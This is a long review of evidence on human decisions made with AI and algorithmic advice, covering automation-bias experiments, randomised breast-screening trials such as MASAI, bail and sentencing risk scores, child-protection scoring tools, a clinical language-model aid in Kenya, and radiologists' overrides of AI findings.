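When the mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were on average about 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the harsh one, and about 1.6 points if they thought an algorithm had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

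The result suggests that teachers take harshness from a machine as a sign of competence. This tendency appeared stronger among teachers who were younger, more highly educated and more confident with technology, although the differences between groups are uncertain. Goulas and colleagues measured the teachers' opinions of the grader after the teachers had marked the work, so some may have formed their opinion to fit the mark they gave. In the benefit office, where the worst errors are wrongful refusals, deferring to a harsh machine would do more damage than deferring to a lenient one.

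However, the label matters less than the suggested mark itself. That mark was wrong by three points, and teachers who were told it came from a human colleague still ended up nearly half that distance from the fair mark, even with the correct answers in front of them. Hiding that a recommendation came from an AI would therefore leave most of the problem in place. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever label it had.

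### Friend or enemy aircraft

Military decisions are hard to study with real officers, so Horowitz and Kahn tested a simplified decision on 9,000 adults in nine countries in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Participants had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

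The share of people who switched their answers after AI advice was 20% among those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with somewhat more, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But these figures combine helpful switches, made when the advice was right, with harmful ones, made when it was wrong. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 even in the untimed practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice from any source.

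Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) distinguished good switches from bad ones in a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* They ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the original survey. When the AI's advice was wrong and the aircraft was visible clearly enough to check, the estimated chance of following the advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

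Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft, getting 77% right in practice compared with 52% for the public. The estimates adjust for practice scores, though five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public also took the survey three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups showed "algorithm aversion", meaning that they rejected correct advice, in about 45% of trials. This figure probably includes people who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change. Only about half the trials contained correct advice, so if the figure included only real rejections, about nine in ten people who received correct advice would have turned it down, including cadets who could identify most of the aircraft unaided. The experiment therefore gives almost no evidence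 about under-reliance, though its evidence about over-reliance is fairly good.

### Explanations and confidence scores

An AI can explain its advice or state how sure it is, to help people tell good advice from bad. In their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither made a detectable difference to augmentation or synergy, and suggested that researchers might shift their effort elsewhere. Some kinds of explanation may still help. The meta-analysis included too few experiments to show whether one kind works with one type of AI and not with another. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, for example, physicians read radiology cases with GPT-4's help, and the format of its explanations affected their results.

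In *AutoAnalysis*, however, experiments with explanations showed more augmentation than those without. Vaccaro and colleagues report no matching gain in synergy, and they treat the augmentation finding as a lead to follow up because they tested many features at once. The two results could both hold if explanations mainly persuade people to accept the AI's advice. When the AI is better at the task than they are, accepting more of its advice raises their scores even if they get no better at spotting its errors. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review of AI for thyroid scans, gives a similar warning about heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the AI. A plausible heatmap doesn't show that the AI reasoned soundly, and it doesn't prevent over-reliance.

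Confidence scores help people only if the scores track the AI's errors, and GPT-5-mini's hardly did in the deferral experiment by Xu and colleagues. People do respond to signals of reliability. In the aircraft experiment, cadets switched their answers after 8.5% of recommendations from a source described as extensively tested and 4.6% of those from a source described as still in testing, although both sources were equally accurate by design. The cadets' instinct was sensible, because a tested system is usually more reliable outside a laboratory. But a supplier could change how much officials rely on a system by changing its description.

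### What fixed cases with known answers leave out

To compare people fairly, researchers show them all the same cases, so participants don't produce the cases themselves, for example by taking a scan. The review of thyroid scans describes an exception, in which Edström and colleagues had 20 operators scan the same five patients with an ultrasound system that included AI. The operators' recommendations on whether to take a tissue sample were right 69.8% of the time before they saw the AI's output and 69.2% afterwards. The AI's own accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe, because the angle, pressure and focus determine the image it analyses. Five patients are too few for a general conclusion, but a study using stored images would have missed this variation.

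Written cases have the same gap. In a written case, a doctor has already questioned the patient and selected the facts that matter. GPT-4's 16-point lead measured its performance on such summaries. In the benefit office, much of an official's contribution may lie in noticing that a medical letter is missing and asking for it, which experiments with complete files cannot measure. Radiologists' gains from contextual information suggest that such contributions are real.

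Published cases may also favour the AI if they were in its training data. The researchers who tested GPT-4's explanations used well-known cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They doubt that GPT-4 had memorised the cases, since it made frequent mistakes, and they based their main conclusions on comparisons between groups that all had its help.

The mix of cases is artificial too. Half the heart sounds were abnormal, and 30% of the later mammogram suggestions were wrong, so these catch rates are as hard to apply to ordinary work as those from the monitoring experiments. Many of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected also used a single accuracy score, which can't show whether people prevented a few very harmful errors, such as missed cancers.

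Finally, an answer key does not account for reasons outside it. In comments at the end of their survey, some of the Greek teachers objected that a fair mark depends on the pupil as well as the answers. They mentioned illness, learning difficulties, abuse at home, and a girl whose family would marry her off at 12 if she had to repeat a year. Raising that girl's mark would count as an error in the experiment.

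## Randomised and large trials in working services

A hospital or agency can test a division of work with its own staff and cases, then follow what happens to the people concerned. Breast screening has the best trials of this kind. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every scan, most scans show no sign of cancer, and radiologists are scarce. Researchers have therefore varied the number of radiologists who read each scan and the AI's role.

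### Sweden's MASAI trial

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how the trial worked at four screening sites in southwest Sweden:

1. After each scan, a computer randomly assigned the woman to AI-supported reading or to the usual two radiologists without AI.
2. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave the scan a risk score from 1 to 10.
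3. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read scans that scored 10.
4. The radiologists saw the score from the start. On scans scoring 8 or more they could also display marks on suspicious areas, after first reading the scan without them.
5. The radiologists decided whom to recall for further tests. Their instructions were to recall the riskiest 1% unless the alarm was obviously false.

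This is the cautious form of deferral mentioned earlier. The same 16 radiologists read scans from both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the main outcome, interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

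| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI arrangement cut the radiologists' readings by 44% and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Lund University researchers led the trial, with funding from the Swedish Cancer Society, regional cancer centres and the government.

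The result on interval cancers is weaker than some accounts suggest. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%, but the true difference could plausibly range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers designed the trial to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did.

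AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. The other 65 or so may be cancers that would have surfaced at the next screening or later, in which case finding them early could help. But some may be harmless growths that would never have troubled the woman, and treating those only does harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless. This favours the first explanation, but the next round of screening will be a better test. Until then, the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% needs some caution, because finding harmless cancers also raises that figure.

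### Germany's PRAIM study

The German study was much larger, but radiologists chose when to use the AI. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Varying pairs of radiologists, drawn from a group of 119, read the women's scans. A woman counted in the AI group if at least one of her two readers used the AI. The researchers came from the University of Lübeck, several screening centres and Vara, the company that sells the system.

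Vara's software tagged the least suspicious scans, 59% of those in the AI group, as "normal". If a radiologist judged a scan normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert marked the area and prompted a second look. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their judgement after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Only longer follow-up can show how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts had marked cancers.

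The main difficulty is that a scan's group depended on which software the radiologist chose. Some radiologists read the scans tagged "normal" in the AI software and then switched to their ordinary software for the harder ones, partly because the AI software lacked some useful features. The researchers learned of this while collecting data and had to change their analysis. They gave more weight to scans that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given who read them and whether the AI had tagged them normal.

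| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubles the gain in cancers found and turns a clear increase in recalls into a slight decrease. Eisemann and colleagues got similar results with several other methods of adjustment. The German result would be much less convincing without MASAI, which assigned its groups at random and also found more cancers without more false alarms.

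### Stockholm's ScreenTrustCAD study

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) compared different ways of reading scans on the same group of women. At Capio Sankt Göran Hospital, two radiologists and an AI system from the company Lunit independently read the scans of 55,581 women. If any of the three readings was abnormal, two radiologists discussed the scan and decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers could then work out which women each combination of readers would have sent to that discussion, and what happened to those women. Public bodies and a cancer charity funded the study, and Lunit reimbursed the hospital's costs.

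| Who does the first reading | Scans sent to discussion | Women recalled without cancer | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,379 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,295 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 615 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,447 | 269 |

The AI flagged 19 cancers that neither radiologist had flagged, and the radiologists flagged 23 that the AI had not. One radiologist with AI therefore found more cancers than either two radiologists or the AI alone, which is synergy if the number of cancers found is the only measure. But compared with the AI alone, one radiologist with AI found 15 more cancers and recalled 680 more women who didn't have cancer, about 45 for each extra cancer. A screening service would have to judge whether finding the extra cancers justifies the extra recalls.

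The study probably understates what the AI can find. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that radiologists in the discussion were quicker to dismiss a scan that only the AI had flagged, knowing two colleagues had seen nothing wrong. Because every woman received all three readings, the study can't compare interval cancers between the arrangements.

### Letting the system clear scans alone

All three studies kept people involved in at least some cases. Even in the "AI alone" row, radiologists discuss each flagged scan before anyone is recalled. But no radiologist would look at the other 94%, and several sets of figures suggest how much would be lost.

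Lång and colleagues broke down the results for the first 39,996 women in MASAI's AI group by risk score. The system gave no score for 306 of them, and screening found no cancer in any of those women.

| Risk score | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |
| 8 to 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |

If the system had cleared every scan scoring 1 to 7, it would have spared radiologists about two thirds of their remaining readings. The service would have missed up to six of the 244 cancers and avoided recalling 253 women who didn't have cancer. But some women came with a lump or another symptom, so the service would need a separate way to examine them.

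PRAIM's results support the same conclusion. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose scans were among the 154,891 tagged "normal", and found 20 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues recalculated their results as if nobody had read those 154,891 scans. The AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the control group, and recalls would have been 15% lower. This is a practical example of the break-even problem, because cancer is very rare among scans tagged "normal".

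These calculations are about scans that radiologists did read. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a Spanish study that used the arrangement in a screening workflow. The study, led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot of Reina Sofía University Hospital in Córdoba and published in March 2026, included 31,301 women. The AI classified low-risk scans as normal by itself, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Compared with ordinary double reading, the radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women.

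Recalls rose too, from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about seven more women recalled for each extra cancer found. All the increase came from ordinary mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image, recalls and cancers found stayed stable. Judging by the reported statistics, the researchers applied both strategies to the same women, since two separate groups of this size could easily have differed by that much by chance. If so, radiologists also read the scans that the AI had cleared, so no woman yet depended on the AI alone.

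In the UK's GEMINI study, by contrast, people read every scan as usual, and senior radiologists then took another look at those that only the AI had flagged (*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). A service that wants to find more cancers might choose this arrangement, but one that is short of radiologists would gain more from automatic clearing. Dembrower and colleagues warn that automatic clearing raises questions of medical responsibility and public acceptance, because no doctor would see most of the scans.

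### A risk score for judges

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed a trial that members of their team ran in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or to require a cash deposit. A scoring formula called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and eight or so facts about criminal history to estimate the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A second formula turns these estimates into a recommendation. The trial covered 1,891 cases and randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation.

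| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Decisions to require cash | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The score changed some decisions but hardly changed how many people had to pay. If every decision had followed the score, about 36% of people would have had to pay cash.

To find out whether the decisions improved, the researchers had to deal with what statisticians call selective labels. If the judge requires cash, nobody can observe how that person would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment gets round part of this problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group contains 1,000 people:

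| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature bond | 750 | 730 |
| Of these, missed court | 120 | 110 |
| Required to pay cash | 250 | 270 |

Because the groups were formed at random, about the same number of people in each would miss court if released. Ten fewer people missed court in the group with the score, so the judge must have required cash from ten more of the people who would have missed it. But the judge required cash from 20 more people in total, and the other ten would have come to court anyway, so the score prevented ten errors and caused ten others. This calculation doesn't require knowing how many people in each group would have missed court, because that number cancels out.

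In the trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate on any of the three outcomes. The score alone was worse than the judge at predicting who would miss court or commit a violent crime, whether or not the judge saw the score. Most of its extra errors were recommendations to require cash bail from people who would have behaved well. A large language model also did worse than the judge, but models tested by 2024 are a poor guide to current ones.

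The comparison with the score alone is less certain than the comparison between the judge's two sets of decisions. No one in the trial received a decision from the score alone, so the researchers could calculate only a range for its error rate. They also tested the same recommendation against each outcome separately. If the formula recommended cash bail because someone might miss court, the analysis of violent crime counted that as an error unless the person committed a violent crime, and only 5% did. The data were interim, and the researchers present the results as an illustration of their method.

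Outcomes are clearer in screening than in court because the radiologist's decision doesn't affect whether a tumour is present. A biopsy can confirm a tumour, and many missed tumours are found within two years. In court, the decision determines what researchers can observe and may change how the person behaves. People also disagree about which decisions are right. For example, requiring cash from someone who would have missed one hearing may still be too harsh. In *Man and machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the wider evidence and concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

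### A child protection hotline

One way to avoid the problem of selective labels is to measure what happens to everyone afterwards, rather than mark individual decisions as right or wrong. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, did this in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers have minutes to decide whether to investigate a reported family. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months. It randomly assigned each household to have its algorithm score shown to the team or hidden, and households kept that assignment if they were reported again. The Centre for Social Data Analytics, which built the tool, also supplied the random assignments.

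The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. It was based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation. The team heard the allegation before seeing the score, and could ignore the score. Workers noted the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

Grimon and Mills then linked the children to hospital records for the whole state. Children whose teams had access to the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children. The share of families investigated stayed about the same, so the teams apparently made better choices about which families to investigate.

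Children with high scores were no more likely to be investigated, so the teams hadn't simply followed the score. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score spared the teams a search through a family's history and left more time to compare it with the new allegation. This fits Amin and colleagues' model, in which advice helps most when the person and the system have different evidence. The teams could have looked up nearly everything the algorithm used, but they may not have managed to do so in a few minutes.

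The evidence is encouraging but not overwhelming. The result for the index was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the researchers had specified its six parts in advance but not the index itself. Several of the parts showed significant reductions only among children referred in the first year, who were followed for longer. Hospital visits are an indirect measure of maltreatment. The finding that teams with the score would outperform the score alone is based on estimates, because the agency could not legally let the algorithm decide.

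Some US states have held back from using such tools because they fear racial bias. In this trial, teams with the score investigated Black children with low scores less often, without a detectable increase in harm. But under 4% of the children were recorded as Black, too few to settle the question of racial bias.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom and colleagues (2025) tested a language model during ordinary appointments at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Penda Health, which runs the clinics, carried out the study with OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model powered the tool. The tool checked clinicians' notes as they worked and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red marking a likely serious mistake. As with the German safety net, a person made the first judgement.

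The researchers randomly assigned clinicians, not patients, to work with or without the tool. The study covered 39,849 visits, and independent doctors rated the records from a sample of them. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so a real benefit could be hard to detect. But the raters worked from written records, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make care look better than it was. The companies that built and used the tool also ran the study, which is another reason for an independent trial that follows patients' health.

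### How far the results carry

A trial with many cases may include few decision-makers. MASAI screened more than 100,000 women, but only 16 radiologists read their scans. About 170 social workers took part in the child protection meetings. The court trial evaluated one judge, as Grimon and Mills point out, so more cases would not show how a different judge would use the score.

Experience probably matters too. Fourteen of MASAI's 16 radiologists had worked in breast imaging for more than five years, and only those with more than two years could read a scan alone. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, experience also helped radiologists catch wrong suggestions. A clinic with junior staff may not get MASAI's results if it drops the second reader.

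The system a hospital buys may also differ from the one in the trial. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7 with a newer version on past scans from Norway. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one, but did no better on interval cancers. Under MASAI's rules, two radiologists would therefore see more of the detectable cancers. This is probably an improvement, but no trial has tested it.

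The same system can behave differently in a new place. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's screening AI in the background at 12 NHS sites, its scores differed so much from those on earlier scans that they had to reset the threshold. A service that copied a threshold from a published trial could send its radiologists far too many scans, or too few.

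Finally, the benefit depends on what the AI replaces. Louis, Wakelin and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*, note that in the United States one radiologist normally reads each scan and women attend every year. MASAI saved work by dropping the second reader for most women. To save as much work, an American clinic with only one reader would have to let the system clear scans without a radiologist, which MASAI did not test.

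## Records of real decisions and overrides

Few organisations run trials, but many keep records of what a system recommended, what the person decided and what happened afterwards. These records can cover dozens of judges or hundreds of radiologists doing their ordinary work, whereas the Wisconsin court trial tested one judge. Often, though, researchers can't simply pick out the overrides and see how they turned out, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

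### What a jailed defendant would have done

The Wisconsin researchers faced the selective labels problem, in which the true outcomes (the "labels") are known only for some people. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that nobody finds out how a defendant who was refused bail would have behaved if released. Employers likewise never see how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

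In a made-up example, a judge and an algorithm would each release 80 of the same 100 defendants, but they would choose different groups of 80. Misconduct here means missing court or being arrested again.

| Judge's decision | Algorithm's recommendation | Defendants | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 70 | 8 |
| Release | Jail | 10 | 4 |
| Jail | Release | 10 | Unknown |
| Jail | Jail | 10 | Unknown |

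The judge's 80 releases led to 12 cases of misconduct. The algorithm's 80 would have led to between 8 and 18, depending on how ten people the judge had jailed would have behaved if released. Researchers can't safely estimate this from released defendants who look similar on paper, because the judge may have jailed those ten for a reason that isn't in the file. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that such unrecorded information makes the problem worse.

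Courts with many judges can help solve part of this problem. If judges work rotating shifts, defendants are assigned to them nearly at random, so each judge sees much the same mix of people. Economists call this quasi-random assignment. Suppose a more lenient judge saw 100 comparable defendants and released 78 of the 80 whom the algorithm would have released, and nine of those 78 committed misconduct. Allowing for the two who were detained, the algorithm's total would be between 9 and 11, fewer than the first judge's 12. If no judge is that lenient, researchers plot each judge's release rate for this group against the misconduct rate among those released, and extend the line to the point where a judge would release everyone in the group.

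An older method called contraction starts from the people a lenient judge released, whose behaviour after release is known. The algorithm then "jails" the riskiest of them until it has released as few people as a stricter judge, and researchers compare the two misconduct rates. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), researchers used contraction in 2017 to show that algorithms could outperform some judges.

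### Bail judges with and without a risk score

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used quasi-random assignment to compare an algorithm with bail judges who worked without one. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) report in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that this simulation suggested letting the algorithm choose whom to detain could cut crime by up to 24% without putting more people in jail. But the simulation couldn't show what happens when a judge sees the algorithm's score and makes the final decision, which is how courts generally use these algorithms.

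Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Their records covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm recommended detention in about 16% of cases, and the judges overrode 54% of those recommendations. They also overrode 12% of the recommendations to release. Some of these release overrides may not have been deliberate, because the study counted defendants as detained if they couldn't pay the bail a judge had set.

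The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so a judge who was more lenient than the algorithm but ranked defendants in the same order would score the same. On average, the defendants' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

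These results depend on the extrapolation between judges. When Angelova and colleagues instead made only best-case and worst-case assumptions about the jailed defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

The score alone did worse than the judge in the Wisconsin trial, but that trial and this study addressed different questions, so their results don't necessarily conflict. The Wisconsin score was much stricter than the judge, which explains much of its disadvantage. A comparison at equal release rates removes that difference in strictness. The Wisconsin judge may also have been one of the skilled minority.

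The skilled and unskilled judges in the city overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on the factors it used. They had similar politics and years of experience, though the skilled judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to have been how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the unskilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The unskilled judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses.

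The less skilled judges were also more easily swayed by other people's cases. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the research, reports that after these judges heard about an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by up to about 12 percentage points over the next few work periods. The skilled judges' rate hardly changed after such news.

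An earlier draft of the paper (2022) found that the less skilled judges' overrides widened the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk, while the skilled judges' overrides generally narrowed it. This counts against one possible defence of the less skilled judges, that they gave up some accuracy to treat racial groups more equally.

The 90% figure may not apply to officials who meet the people they judge. These bail judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video link and lasted less than five minutes. Most of what they knew about a defendant was on the same few pages as the score. In Amin and colleagues' model, a person has least to add when their evidence overlaps heavily with the algorithm's, as these judges' evidence did.

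### Overrides that serve another purpose

Bail judges in that city could legally consider only the risk of misconduct, so misconduct was a fair test of their decisions. Sentencing has several aims, so an override that looks like a bad prediction may have been made for another reason.

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just above and below the score at which the recommendation changed. Those who narrowly qualified for an alternative to prison were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score therefore influenced judges, although they followed fewer than half of the recommendations for an alternative to prison.

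The researchers then compared how outcomes changed for defendants who were eligible for a score and for those who weren't. Overall incarceration stayed the same, but judges had apparently moved prison time from people with low scores to people with high ones. The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the score less as the years passed.

Age explains part of this result. Young people reoffend more, so they received high risk scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. Use of the score raised the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and full compliance with its recommendations would have raised it by 15 points. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that strict adherence would have reduced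 incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

These lenient overrides look like mistakes if reoffending is the only outcome counted. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that counting only reoffending may have led earlier studies, including the one by Kleinberg and colleagues, to overestimate how badly judges predict. Some of the judges' use of discretion is harder to defend, because in the courts where the score had the most influence, they were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores.

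In *Striking a Balance* (2023), Assamidanov and Powell found that when parole officers overrode an algorithm to supervise someone more strictly, reoffending fell. However, closer supervision might reduce reoffending for almost anyone, so the finding is clearer evidence for stricter supervision than for the officers' judgement of who needed it.

### A hiring test and a broken risk score

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied managers who could overrule a hiring test. According to Angelova and colleagues, managers who overruled the test more often made worse hires overall. This counts against the idea that managers mostly use their discretion to spot talent that the test misses. The finding doesn't show how rejected applicants would have performed, and a manager with a weak pool of applicants might both overrule the test more often and make worse hires.

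A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed a more direct test of whether people notice errors. Workers on the county's child protection hotline decide which reports to investigate, and from August 2016 they saw a risk score from 1 to 20 for most families. For a time the software wrongly entered zero for some facts about families, so the score was sometimes wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score workers saw and the decision they made.

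In the Allegheny County evaluation that Green cites, workers were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when its score was wrong. This held even for the highest-risk label, where a worker who wanted to drop the case needed a supervisor's approval. The workers had the caller's account and could look up the family's records themselves, so they could sometimes see a history where the software had recorded none. Chouldechova and co-authors (2022) later called decisions to go against a wrong score "corrective overrides". This is one of the few cases in which researchers could identify a real system's errors without waiting for outcomes.

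Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so the workers were usually not resisting a large error. The study also measured whether decisions fitted the correct score, not whether they protected children. The randomised trial in Colorado is better evidence on protection because it followed children's hospital visits.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that people had miscalculated. For violent offences, the judges tended to accept mistakenly lenient recommendations but discounted mistakenly harsh ones, so the direction of an error can affect whether anyone corrects it.

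### Radiologists and blood clots

In medicine, experts can often re-examine the evidence, because a scan remains available whatever the doctor decided. Researchers at Northwell Health, a hospital network in New York, studied 32,501 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) gives the main results of their study, which was published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in 2026. The radiologists, who could see the AI's output, agreed with it on 97.8% of scans. Specialists reviewed the rest and sided with the radiologist in 88.7% of them.

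| Disagreement | Radiologist was right |
|---|---|
| AI flagged a clot, radiologist saw none | 85.6% |
| Radiologist found a clot, AI saw none | 89.8% |

That works out at about 630 correct overrides and 80 incorrect ones, which raised accuracy by about 1.7 percentage points over the AI alone. The proportion depends on the reviewers. *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* (Carey, 2024) describes the team's earlier analysis of the same scans, in which the radiologist was right in only 77% of disagreements. Both proportions are far above the half needed for overrides to be worthwhile.

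The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) cites the result as evidence for investing in experienced staff. The result does show that these radiologists improved on this AI, but the specialists reviewed only the disagreements. If the AI missed a clot and the radiologist, relying on it, missed the clot too, the scan counted as an agreement and was not reviewed. The study therefore can't measure automation bias, and the radiologists' true catch rate is probably lower than the results suggest.

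The radiologists also had the advantage of seeing the AI's answer before giving their own. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* describes running an AI on scans from 3,316 other patients after radiologists had read them. Of the 717 patients with clots, the radiologists had missed 60 and the AI missed 23. The AI was right in roughly 70 of the 95 disagreements. The two results don't conflict, because the hospitals and possibly the software differed. But a radiologist who is usually right when disagreeing with an AI answer they have already seen isn't necessarily better than the AI at reading scans.

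Override rates alone are a poor guide to which radiologists use the AI well, because the same rate can apparently come from ignoring the system or from checking it closely. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked 389 radiologists who read 117,063 scans for the same condition at another American hospital system. Some rejected half of the clots that the AI flagged, and others accepted nearly all. The study also recorded how often each radiologist hovered the mouse over the AI's alerts. Those who rarely did so and those who did so most often both agreed with about 81% of the flagged clots, while those in between agreed with 91%.

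In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged, but in the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking. Follow-up scans could help distinguish these explanations, but only 3.8% of patients had one within 30 days. Even a follow-up scan that shows no clot doesn't prove that the AI was wrong, since treatment may have removed the clot.

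### Storm tracks and driverless cars

Hurricane forecasts don't have the selective labels problem, because the storm's actual track is always observed. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center consult many computer models to produce the official forecasts. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026) describes how the center began experimenting with new AI models in 2025. That season, the AI models' track forecasts were more accurate than the official ones at nearly every forecast period, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026).

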